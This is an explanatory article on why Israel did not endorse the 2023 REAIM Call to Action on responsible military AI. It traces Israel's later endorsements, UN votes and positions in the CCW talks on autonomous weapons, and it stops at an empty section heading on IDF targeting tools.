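# Why Israel did not endorse the 2023 REAIM Call to Action on military AI

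## What the Call to Action said and which states endorsed it

Governments, companies and researchers met in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023 for the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where they discussed how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The summit ended with the REAIM Call to Action, a joint text of 25 points that any state could endorse. States that endorse it appear on a public list but take on no legal duty. Israel is not on the list. In a report from the closing day, carried by the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder, Reuters wrote that Israel "participated in the conference but did not sign the statement." Reuters did not name an Israeli delegate or give a reason.

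### The summit and its scope

The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence organised the summit and South Korea co-hosted it, according to the Government of the Netherlands. In a letter to parliament that June, the two responsible ministers counted around 2,000 participants from more than 100 countries, and 80 national delegations (Government of the Netherlands, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2023). Most of the programme was open, and outside organisations ran most of the more than 45 break-out sessions, on subjects such as drone swarms, bias in data and AI in nuclear command. The governments also met in private. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* describes a roundtable of 80 states on the second day, many of them represented by ministers. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine the year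 before, and Ukraine did not attend.

Until then, governments had discussed military AI mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. A group of government experts has met there since 2016 to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision. It produced eleven non-binding principles in 2019. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey of the field in the American Journal of International Law, notes that the group's members still could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons or on whether the outcome of the talks should be binding.

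The Dutch hosts chose a much broader subject for REAIM. Their letter to parliament mentions data analysis, intelligence and surveillance, and decision support, which is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to the people who decide. The ministers told parliament that this went beyond the mandate of the Geneva group, and that REAIM was no substitute forum for decisions on autonomous weapons. An internal Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs memo from April 2023, *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans*, adds that binding agreements on military AI make sense only if enough countries support them. This partly explains why the hosts settled for such a mild text, since they wanted both the United States and China to endorse it, as both did.

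### What endorsers agreed to

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) is four pages long. A short preamble and sixteen points contain the endorsers' shared views on military AI, and the remaining nine points are appeals to states, companies and researchers. The words "weapon" and "autonomous" do not appear in it.

The Call to Action stresses in its preamble that armed forces should use AI "in full accordance with international legal obligations." Point 10 applies the same standard to the data that go into AI systems, from collection to deletion. The Call to Action does not name international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect, and take precautions before they strike. That law already binds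 every state, so on this subject the endorsers promised only to obey existing obligations.

In point 6, the endorsers write that "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for any decision in which armed forces use AI. This is the only sentence in the 25 points built on "we will", and probably the closest the text comes to a commitment about how a military operates. In point 12 they address safeguards and human oversight, while bearing in mind "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities." They do not define oversight or specify at what stage of an attack a person has to decide. In point 13 they add that personnel should understand the systems they use well enough to know their limits, including the effect of biased data.

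The passages on shared practice are more numerous and softer. Endorsers see a need to exchange lessons about reducing risk (point 8), promote the exchange of good practices so that states understand one another's policies (point 14), and encourage states to build up knowledge together (point 18). They also encourage companies to share their practices, while allowing for "national security considerations" and commercial secrets (point 23). The points about exchange between states include no such allowance, which may matter to a secretive military. However, those points set out no procedure for requesting classified documents, so nobody could have used them to force the release of one.

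The Call to Action covers national frameworks in a single sentence, point 19, where the endorsers ask each state to draw up its own "frameworks, strategies and principles" for responsible military AI. They set no deadline or minimum content.

The endorsers also see potential benefits in military AI. They recognise in point 2 that it could reduce harm to civilians. In point 8 they acknowledge a concern of governments worried about falling behind their enemies, which is that adopting it too slowly may put a state at a military disadvantage. The same point warns that adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm.

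The Call to Action has no legal force and prohibits nothing. It provides for no inspections, no reporting and no body to judge whether endorsers have kept their word. Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law at Utrecht University, asked on the day it was issued where the enforcement mechanism was, and objected that states could now develop whatever they liked so long as they called it responsible. Teeratanabodee (2023), in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, was milder in her criticism but thought the appeals too weak for such an urgent subject. She wanted each supporting state to draw up a roadmap that the next summit could check. She also objected that the text treats logistics software and "killer robots" alike, though they need different rules.

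The Call to Action "holds no legal status at present," as The Jewish Press (2023), an American newspaper, told its readers. Endorsing it would not have legally bound Israel or obliged it to withdraw or disclose any system. The newspaper's comparison with Israel's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is therefore weak, because that treaty binds its members and subjects them to inspections. Any Israeli objection had to concern something other than legal obligations, such as the political weight of the promise or where the process might lead. The second concern is at least plausible, because the Dutch ministers told parliament that the text was a first step and that their eventual aim was international agreement on norms for military AI. The summit documents do not show whether anyone in the Israeli government reasoned that way.

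### How many endorsed, and who else did not

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) published the text with an official list of 57 endorsers. The list includes Palestine, so describing the endorsers as "57 states" means counting Palestine as a state. Every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia endorsed the text, as did several of Israel's neighbours and near neighbours: Jordan, Iraq, Kuwait, Qatar and Yemen.

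Other figures are also widely cited. The highest comes from Wopke Hoekstra, the Dutch foreign minister and the summit's host, who said in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* (2023) that "more than 60 countries have already endorsed the Call to Action." Reuters used the same figure that day, and the Israeli news site Ynetnews wrote "over 60 countries." Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* gave the number as 60.

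The published list does not support these numbers. By June, Hoekstra had himself co-signed a letter telling parliament that "more than 50" countries had endorsed the call, with a footnote citing the list. The minister most likely rounded up or used a tally that the ministry had not yet settled, and the press repeated his number. Reuters later lowered its figure slightly. Lee's 2024 report on the second summit, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, put the earlier total at "around 60 nations". Just Security and the American Journal of International Law both give 57, which is the most reliable figure.

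The technology site TechSpot made a more serious error when it reported that "all attendees apart from Israel" had signed. There were 80 delegations present and 57 names on the list, so at least 23 delegations did not endorse the call. Courthouse News, using the rounder figure for endorsers, counted twenty and added that their reasons "weren't immediately clear." TechSpot's error probably arose because it gave the inflated number of endorsers, "over 60 countries", as the attendance, and because Israel was the only non-signing participant that Reuters had mentioned.

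Just Security names India, Brazil and South Africa among the states that attended but did not endorse. Drishti IAS, an Indian exam-preparation service, says instead that India did not participate. Neither gives a source for this, but Just Security's account is much more detailed and deserves more trust. Austria is also missing from the list of endorsers, and Just Security counts it among the non-endorsers without explicitly saying that it attended. The American Journal of International Law lists Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa as "notable absences."

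These states did not necessarily hold back for the same reason. Just Security describes South Africa and Austria as governments that want autonomous weapons banned outright, and it left open whether such governments saw the talk of "responsible" AI as a help or a threat to that goal. The Call to Action may have been too weak for them. Austria did later endorse the third summit's text, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The Dutch ministers wrote in June 2023 only that some countries had "not yet" been able to join, based on various considerations, and that they would keep those countries involved. They did not name the countries or describe the considerations.

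### The US Political Declaration

On the summit's second day, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Hoekstra thanked Washington from the podium and called the Declaration a response to the Call to Action, but neither text refers to the other. Like the Call to Action, the Declaration is non-binding and covers military AI in general. The US State Department (2023) described the Declaration as complementary to the Geneva talks and independent of them.

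The American declaration is more specific than the Call to Action, listing safeguards where the Call's endorsers "stress the importance" of them. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the twelve guidelines of the February version. Under these guidelines, states should carry out legal reviews or take similar steps to keep their use of AI within international humanitarian law, which the American drafters, unlike the Dutch, mention by name. Senior officials should oversee any system whose use could have grave consequences, including weapons. Each system should have a defined purpose, and its makers should test it against that purpose throughout its life. Operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

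No other government publicly joined this first version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The United States revised the text and relaunched it in November 2023, and more than 50 countries had endorsed it by March 2024.

The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures instead of twelve, and some of the changes made it easier to accept. It leaves out the nuclear guideline, a request that states discuss how to apply the guidelines to their exports of military AI, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The February version called for systems with "auditable" methods and data, which the November version changed to methods and data that a state's own "relevant defense personnel" can audit. In their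 paper *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) write that this measure does not require anyone outside a state's defence establishment to be able to examine its systems. Both men worked at the Pentagon, and Shawn Steene had helped to develop the text. Endorsing states undertake to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each state judges for itself what is appropriate.

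Commentators often confuse the Call to Action with the Declaration. Both came out of the same summit in the same week, neither is legally binding, and they eventually had similar numbers of endorsers, with the US Department of Defense reporting almost 60 for the Declaration. The IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* already confused them when it reported on the summit. It described the American proposal and then wrote that "the US and China signed the declaration alongside more than 60 nations." China had endorsed the Call to Action, and in February 2023 the Declaration had no public supporter except the United States. The confusion is especially misleading about Israel, which later endorsed the Declaration. A reader who takes the two texts for one will conclude either that Israel rejected both or that it changed its mind about the Call to Action.

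## Reasons given for Israel's decision

The Israeli government does not appear to have explained its decision publicly. No statement on it from the foreign or defence ministry has been found in Hebrew or English, and none of the main press reports from February 2023 quotes an Israeli official. The available evidence is one sentence about motive on an Israeli news site, a comparison in an American newspaper, and ten years of statements by Israeli diplomats about military AI on other occasions.

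### What the press reported in 2023

Sterling's Reuters report from the summit, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), gives no reason for Israel's decision. Sterling wrote that the United States and "other powerful countries" had been reluctant to accept legal limits on military AI because they feared that limits might put them at a disadvantage to rivals, but did not apply this to Israel.

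Ynetnews reported that Israel feared "a disadvantage against its enemies" and so preferred not to be bound. It cites no official, document or anonymous source for this claim. Its reporter may have heard it from someone in government, or may have taken Sterling's general remark and applied it to Israel. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the two articles share other details, including the figure of 60 countries and the background about ChatGPT and Ukraine's use of facial recognition. Sterling was also writing about legal limits, whereas Ynetnews gave the fear as a reason for not endorsing a text that it had described as having no legal status.

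In its nuclear comparison, The Jewish Press cited Israel's refusal of international safeguards at some of its nuclear sites, which it called a "self-defensive policy". The newspaper quoted nobody and did not say that Israel stayed out of the Call to Action for the same reason, though a reader could infer this.

The cause may also have been bureaucratic delay. The Dutch ministers wrote that some countries had "not yet" been able to join, and Israel has been slow to review such texts. In June 2022, after several years of consultations on a different political declaration, its delegate in Geneva said that an interagency review of the draft was still under way. A slow review could explain why Israel was not on the list on the closing day, but it is a weaker explanation for its absence in the months that followed.

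### Israel's 2025 submission to the United Nations

Israel set out its general view of military AI two years after the summit, in a short paper it submitted when the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views for a report. The General Assembly had adopted resolution 79/239 on the subject in December 2024, and Israel voted in favour.

Israel opens the paper by saying that the concept of AI is "currently subject to a range of possible interpretations" that states may refine over time. A government that holds this view might hesitate to make a broad promise about AI because it could not be sure how much of its equipment the promise covered. Israel does not draw that conclusion in the paper.

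Israel also asks for a "pragmatic, balanced and incremental" approach and a professional, "non-politicized" discussion that respects the legitimate considerations of all states, especially security. In 2022, its diplomats similarly asked that talks on explosive weapons be "non-contextualized" and that each state discuss only its own practices. Israel presumably wants to keep such meetings from turning into debates about its wars.

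In the paper, Israel also argues that AI may help armed forces comply with international humanitarian law, and that states should therefore not stigmatise the technology. It lists principles that it considers widely shared: military AI must comply with applicable international law, its use should be responsible and enhance international security, and states must ensure accountability through "a responsible chain of human command and control." The practical measures it supports include legal reviews and having senior officials oversee high-consequence systems.

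Much of this is close to what the endorsers of the Call to Action agreed in 2023, so by 2025, at least, Israel did not appear to disagree with its central principles. But the paper is poor evidence of what officials thought in February 2023, because Israel wrote it after endorsing the US Political Declaration and after more than a year of war in Gaza. In the paper, Israel mentions the Declaration with approval but does not mention REAIM or the Call to Action.

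### Israel's position in the talks on autonomous weapons

The record from Geneva is longer, and much of it predates the summit. Speaking as Israel's deputy representative to the Conference on Disarmament, Yaron (2016) praised the CCW in *5th Review Conference CCW* as "the only forum which includes all the most relevant actors." In *GGE on LAWS*, Yaron (2017) called for a "careful and incremental" approach to autonomous weapons and asked delegates to avoid "apocalyptic scenarios."

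Israel's delegates added two arguments in 2019. Segev (2019) told the expert group in *Human Element in the use of lethal force* that people exercise judgment at every stage of a weapon's life, beginning with its design, programming, testing and legal review. The person who decides to use the weapon is responsible for using it lawfully and can limit its use to a certain area or period where the law requires it. On this view, a weapon that picks its own targets may still be under adequate human direction because people have set its limits in advance. Maayan listed possible advantages of such weapons in *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, including better precision and less collateral damage. Maayan said that incremental progress was "the only responsible way to go" because the weapons did not yet exist, and that Israel would find it hard to support a proposal to extend the group's work to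 30 days.

Israel explained its legal position most fully in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General on autonomous weapons. Israel maintains that existing law is sufficient for any future use of these weapons, and that no rule of international law requires "human control". In its view, control, predictability and reliability may help an army follow the rules on distinction or proportionality, but they are not rules themselves, and it would be a mistake to base prohibitions on them.

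The same concern about who decides, and when, came up in September 2026, when the expert group was drafting a definition of autonomous weapons. The draft left out systems whose operators had determined the specific target. The chair proposed excluding these systems only if the operators had also determined the moment of engagement. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate asked the chair to drop this condition because once people have chosen the target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human." Without the condition, fewer systems would count as autonomous. China also preferred to delete it if the group could not agree on a weaker version.

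The group reached consensus on a text on 4 September, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), and passed the question of a treaty to a review conference in November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, including Israel, the United States and Russia. The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any one state could have blocked this agreement, so Israel evidently preferred a vague mandate to a collapse of the talks.

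These statements concern autonomous weapons, which are only part of what the Call to Action covers, and Israel's diplomats made them in a forum that can produce treaties. None of them explains the 2023 decision, but they show what Israel tends to object to. Together with the press reports, they suggest four possible explanations.

### Fear of military disadvantage

The motive Ynetnews reported fits Israel's circumstances. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, the Israeli legal scholar Mimran writes that Israel had to develop advanced military technology because of its long isolation in the Middle East and the threats it faces. A country that relies on a technological lead loses more from restraint than its enemies do, especially when some of those enemies are armed groups, which the summit's hosts did not ask to endorse the call.

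One objection to this explanation is that the Call to Action was non-binding, so a government could have endorsed it and kept using the same systems. The United States, which Sterling says had the same fear of legal limits, endorsed it, as did China.

However, such texts can later influence binding law. Customary international law develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. A political declaration does not create custom, but lawyers can cite it as a sign of what governments accept, and negotiators can copy its wording into a treaty. Some sponsors want their texts to have this kind of influence. Just Security describes how NATO is implementing its own AI principles to establish "common standards and State practice", and the Dutch ministers hoped that REAIM would eventually lead to international norms. An endorsing state would face political consequences sooner.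 If a government has publicly promised to keep humans accountable for AI-assisted decisions, critics will cite that promise whenever one of its strikes goes wrong.

Israel was alert to the legal risk of non-binding declarations eight months before the summit. In *EWIPA Political Declaration*, Maayan (2022) commented on a draft non-binding declaration about explosive weapons in populated areas, insisting that it created no new legal obligations and did not change or interpret existing ones, "including customary international law". Maayan objected to terms with no settled legal meaning, such as "civilian harm", and read "as appropriate" as leaving each state free to decide whether to restrict these weapons beyond what the law requires. Israel valued exchanges of good practice, but only if nobody intended them to develop new law.

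Other states share the worry. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate agreed in September 2026 to join consensus on the Geneva text, but stated for the record that it created no new obligations and that Turkey did not accept its wording as settled custom. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the 2026 REAIM summit, said of the summit's text that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even without a legal commitment, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

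Fear of disadvantage is a coherent motive for not endorsing even a non-binding text, but it doesn't fully explain Israel's decision. Turkey's statement shows that a state can accept a text and record its reservations, and Israel could have done the same in The Hague. The Call to Action was also vaguer than both the document Afina was discussing and the US Political Declaration, which Israel later endorsed. If Israel feared that non-binding commitments would become binding, it is odd that it accepted the more detailed ones.

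### Preference for consensus forums

Israel is a small state that is often in the minority, so it has good reason to prefer the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where it can block a decision it dislikes. At REAIM it could argue its position during the preparations, but once the hosts had a final text, Israel could only endorse it or decline, and the hosts would issue it either way.

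In the 2024 submission, Israel warned that initiatives on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, without its consensus rule and wide participation, "risk not only duplication but fragmentation of approaches." REAIM was arguably such an initiative. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts the summit among the developments that ended the CCW's monopoly on diplomatic talks about AI. The Dutch had not invited Russia, so the summit also fell short of the standard Israel set in 2016, when it valued the CCW for including all the most relevant actors.

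The warning, however, came after the summit and concerned policy on autonomous weapons, and the Dutch had said REAIM would not replace the Geneva talks on that subject. Israel did send a delegation to The Hague, so it was not boycotting the process. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that Israel joined the US Political Declaration, which Washington developed outside the CCW, without a consensus rule and without Russia. A preference for consensus may have made Israel less willing to support REAIM, but it cannot have been a fixed rule.

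### Objection to stigmatising language

Israel has consistently complained about stigma, arguing that these technologies can spare civilians and that diplomats talk too much about the dangers. It made this case in its 2017 request to avoid apocalyptic scenarios, its 2019 list of humanitarian advantages and its 2025 paper.

However, the Call to Action contains little for Israel to object to on this point. It never mentions weapons, and its endorsers recognise that AI could reduce harm to civilians. The references to "slaughterbots" in Sterling's report came from critics who thought the text too weak. An Israeli official could have disliked the tone of the summit, where campaigners and academics played a large part, but that would be more a reason to avoid the event than to refuse the text.

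A related objection, that the legal language is too loose, is more convincing. The Call to Action refers to "human oversight" without defining it. Israel's lawyers had complained about undefined terms in the explosive weapons draft, and they later resisted treating "human control" as a legal requirement. They may have seen the Call to Action as the start of a standard that Israel had not agreed to, which is again the fear that norms will harden.

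### Reluctance to join arms-control texts

The comparison in The Jewish Press suggests that Israel declines agreements like the Call to Action by default. Israel has stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It also did not back the Blueprint for Action at the second REAIM summit, according to Communications of the ACM's *Global Blueprint for Regulating Military AI Proving Elusive*. On this reading, Israel needed no specific objection to the Call to Action.

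Israel's general reluctance to join arms-control agreements does not fully explain why it did not endorse the Call to Action. Israel belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an arms-control treaty, and endorsed the American declaration on the same subject as the Call to Action. It has also signed the Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI, as The Times of Israel's *Israel signs global treaty to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported, although that treaty does not cover national defence. Israel seems to judge each text by who sponsors it and what it might lead to.

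## Israel's endorsements and UN votes after 2023

After the Hague summit, Israel faced further decisions on military AI, and the table below lists the main ones up to November 2026. Israel supported some of the texts and opposed others, so its choices help to test the four explanations. General Assembly resolutions on these subjects are recommendations, so their legal weight is similar to that of the Call to Action. Israel's later votes are weaker evidence about its 2023 decision, because the war in Gaza and a change of administration in Washington came in between.

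| Text | Date | Israel's choice | Overall count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul) | September 2024 | Reportedly did not endorse | About 60 of 96 states endorsed |
| UN resolution 79/239 on military AI | 24 December 2024 | In favour | 159–2–5 |
| Political Declaration | By early 2025 | Endorsed | Almost 60 endorsers |
| UN follow-up resolution on military AI | 1 December 2025 | Against | 167–5–5 |
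| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | Against | 164–6–7 |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | 1 December 2025 | Against | 118–9–44 |
| Pathways to Action (A Coruña) | February 2026 | No endorsement reported | 35 of 85 states endorsed |
| CCW expert group's text on autonomous weapons | September 2026 | Did not block | Consensus |
| CCW review conference mandate | November 2026 | Did not block | Consensus |

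The UN figures give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

### The Seoul summit

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in September 2024. The summit produced the Blueprint for Action, which is voluntary, like the Call to Action, but more concrete. According to Lee's report for Reuters, the Blueprint adds material on risk assessments, human control and ways for states to build confidence in one another. Endorsers also want to stop terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, and to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons.

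About 60 of the 96 states present in Seoul endorsed the Blueprint, and more than thirty declined. The United States endorsed it, but China, which had endorsed the Call to Action, did not. Israel did not endorse it either, according to Communications of the ACM, and does not appear to have publicly explained why. Russia was not invited, though some coverage mistakenly says it attended and refused to endorse.

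The nuclear passage might have discouraged Israel from endorsing the Blueprint, because Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. But the United States, Britain and France all have them and endorsed the Blueprint. The passage also can't explain why Israel did not endorse the Call to Action in The Hague, since that document contains nothing similar.

Days before the Seoul summit, Israel signed the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty, which leaves out national defence. In All Israel News' *Committed to 'responsible innovation and human rights values,' Israel signs global treaty*, Innovation Minister Gila Gamliel called Israel "a full partner in the creation of international policy" on AI. Within about a week of signing, Israel apparently turned down voluntary commitments on military AI.

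### The Political Declaration and the 2024 resolution

Israel did endorse one voluntary text on military AI, the Political Declaration. In its 2025 submission to the UN, Israel wrote that it had "recently endorsed" the declaration, but gave no date. The endorsement came between November 2023, when the United States opened the final version to other states, and the submission, which Israel wrote after the General Assembly vote of 24 December 2024. "Recently" suggests the later part of that period, which would mean Israel joined the American initiative at roughly the time it was staying out of the Blueprint.

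The endorsing states also hold meetings, and Israel said it looked forward to attending them. Its objection to REAIM therefore cannot have been a refusal to discuss its use of military AI with other governments.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI in general, in December 2024. South Korea and the Netherlands, the hosts of the first two REAIM summits, drafted it. The roll-call in the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) lists Israel and the United States among the 159 states in favour. Only Russia and North Korea voted against.

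The resolution was mild. According to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the sponsors wanted states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and to share knowledge with developing countries voluntarily. They also wanted the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, mainly on matters other than autonomous weapons, and to catalogue "existing and emerging normative proposals". Israel voted for the resolution, although this last request could have worried a government that fears new norms.

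Israel's support was qualified. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a table kept by the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, lists Israel, Russia and Iran as states that requested votes on the draft, including votes on single paragraphs. These votes took place in the First Committee, where the Assembly's members deal with disarmament before the final vote. Israel also gave an explanation of vote, a formal statement of its reasons, but the table records only that it gave one.

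Fourteen states abstained in committee on the opening paragraph, which affirms that international law, including human rights law, applies to military AI. Only six abstained on the whole text, which suggests that some of its supporters had doubts about that paragraph. Israel may have been one of them, but the totals do not identify individual states.

### The follow-up resolution on military AI

Israel changed sides a year later, voting against a second resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

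The Dutch and South Korean sponsors' main addition was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. States would discuss the Secretary-General's report, the proposals for norms it listed, and "next steps". Academics, campaigners and companies could also take part. UN staff would write a factual summary, and the secretariat estimated the total cost at less than $80,000. The Dutch delegate told the committee that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to an automatic transcript in the UN's *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

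The addition was small, and Israel had seemed to want something like it. Earlier that year Israel had written that it "sees value in inclusive multilateral discussions" on military AI. At the meeting where the committee voted on the draft, Israel's delegate explained the country's position on other resolutions but gave no reason for opposing this one. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists seven states that explained their positions on the draft, and Israel is not among them.

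The American position changed more sharply. The United States was a sponsor of the 2024 draft as the UN General Assembly circulated it that October. In November 2025 its delegate said the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts to "assert control over AI". The delegate feared the resolution would be a first step towards a "global governance regime", but said Washington still welcomed talks outside the UN.

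Israel probably took the American reversal into account. At the same session, in 2025, the United States and Israel were the only states to oppose a resolution against an arms race in outer space, which members had adopted without a vote in 2024. But Israel did not copy every American vote. According to a transcript in the UN's *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), only two states opposed a resolution on cluster munitions in committee, and the American and Russian delegates both said they had voted against it.

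Whatever influence the American position had in 2025, it cannot explain why Israel did not endorse the Call to Action, because the United States endorsed both that text and the later Blueprint.

The votes on individual paragraphs give some indication of what the resolution's opponents disliked. Russia's delegate complained that two paragraphs promoted the REAIM summits, but no state voted against either one, in committee or in the Assembly. Israel therefore opposed the resolution without voting against its passages on REAIM. It may have abstained on them, as seven to ten states did, or missed the votes.

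Israel probably did not vote against the paragraph on "responsible application" of AI either. Only two states opposed it in committee, and Russia and Iran had both announced that they would. Opposition was strongest, at four votes, to the paragraph that set the length of the Geneva meeting and opened it to campaigners, academics and companies. A vote against that paragraph would fit Israel's wish for discussions free of politics, but without a list of the four states, it is only a guess that Israel was one of them.

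### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Israel did explain its vote on the autonomous weapons resolution, which passed the same day by 164 votes to 6. The Assembly's members called on CCW parties to complete the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations". According to the transcript in the UN's *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), Israel's delegate objected to "prejudgment language". Israel thought the wording implied that the Geneva expert group's work would lead to discussions on a legal framework, which it said was not the group's mandate. The delegate praised the CCW for balancing military and humanitarian concerns and said resolutions like this one did not help it.

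This is the clearest reason Israel gave for any of its three "no" votes that day, and it concerns what the resolution might lead to. The resolution would not itself have limited Israel's weapons. The American delegate objected on almost the same grounds, saying that the language on negotiations went beyond what CCW members had agreed.

Other governments shared the concern without voting against the resolution. Britain spoke for fifteen states, including Canada, Japan and South Korea, which insisted that any negotiations take place in the CCW and that nobody prejudge their outcome. None of the fifteen voted against the resolution, although Poland and Turkey abstained. India also called the CCW the appropriate forum and voted in favour. A preference for the CCW therefore does not by itself explain Israel's vote. Israel must have cared more than these governments about the hint of a treaty,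 or less about being in a small minority.

Three states had opposed the previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and five opposed this one at the same stage.

In the resolution on nuclear command, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the systems used to command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Israel voted against it, as did the United States, Russia, Britain, France and North Korea. Reaching Critical Will lists no Israeli explanation of the vote.

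This vote is weak evidence of Israel's position on REAIM. Britain and France endorsed the Call to Action and did not oppose the follow-up resolution on military AI, so a government could reject the nuclear text and accept the others. Israel has its own reasons to avoid any resolution on how states command nuclear weapons, since supporting one might invite questions about whether it has a nuclear command system.

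### A Coruña and Geneva in 2026

Support had fallen by the third REAIM summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the Pathways to Action on the closing day, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, and neither the United States nor China did. The text was even more detailed than the previous one, with principles on human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Endorsers would also share information about their national oversight where consistent with national security.

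There is no report that Israel endorsed it. If Israel did not, this adds little to the evidence, because most of the governments present, including two of the largest military powers, did not endorse it either. The principles should not have been hard for Israel to accept, because they resemble those in its 2025 submission and in the Political Declaration.

The Geneva exchanges that Israel had voted against took place in June. They were informal, and the only planned result was the factual summary, so states had nothing to endorse or block.

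The CCW talks were different because Israel had a veto there. It did not block the expert group's text in September or the review conference's November mandate to work on a possible accord. A year earlier, it had voted against a General Assembly resolution partly because the wording pointed towards negotiations. The CCW mandate also pointed towards negotiations, though more vaguely. Israel probably let the mandate through because in the CCW it could bargain over the wording and will be able to block the result.

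### Testing the four explanations

Fear of military disadvantage is a weak explanation if it means fear of immediate limits. Israel accepted the more specific American Declaration, and three days of informal talks in Geneva could not have deprived any state of a weapon. The explanation is stronger if it means fear of what a text might later become. Israel stated that objection to the autonomous weapons resolution, and its delegate took a similar position on cybersecurity, telling the committee that states should first agree on how existing law applies and only then consider new rules or norms. However, Israel's vote for the 2024 resolution fits this explanation poorly, because a catalogue of proposed norms is an obvious starting point for writing new ones.

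These votes strengthen the evidence that Israel prefers forums that work by consensus. On the morning it opposed the Geneva exchanges, Israel supported a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, which will meet every year and works by consensus. Its delegate acknowledged that some of Israel's reservations remained unresolved and called consensus the "cornerstone" of the earlier cyber talks. Israel therefore does not object to all UN meetings on security technology, and it can accept an imperfect text when it has had a say in it. REAIM gave Israel less of a say, but so did the American Declaration, which Israel endorsed.

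At the same meeting, Israel also asked for a separate vote on a paragraph that praised a document of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, because Israel and many others had not helped to draft it. The same concern might have made Israel slow to endorse the REAIM text, since the summit's hosts decided its final wording. But the Declaration is again a counterexample, because Israel endorsed it even though the United States had written the first version alone.

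The votes provide almost no evidence that Israel objected to stigmatising language. Israel did not raise this objection when explaining its position on autonomous weapons, where it would have been most relevant. Its closest complaint was about politics in the meetings of the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets standards for international arms sales. In November 2025 Israel abstained on a resolution supporting the treaty, which it had voted for in previous years. Its delegate blamed "blatant attempts to politicize our discussions", according to the UN meeting transcript. Israel's impatience with politicised forums therefore seems to have grown after 2023, so it better explains the 2025 votes than the decision in The Hague.

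Israel has signed the Arms Trade Treaty, though it has not become a full party, and it voted for a military AI resolution drafted by the REAIM hosts, so a blanket refusal of commitments does not explain its 2023 decision. Any convincing account has to explain why Israel accepted that resolution and the American Declaration but not the vaguer Call to Action.

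## Commentary linking the decision to AI targeting in Gaza

Since the Gaza war began in October 2023, commentators have mentioned Israel's refusal to endorse texts on military AI alongside reports that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) use AI to find targets. The IDF's conduct in the war cannot have influenced the decision on the Call to Action, because the summit in The Hague took place almost eight months before it began. But the IDF already had AI targeting tools by the time of the summit, and its officers had begun to talk about them, so a wish to protect those tools could still have played a part.

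### What the IDF was already using

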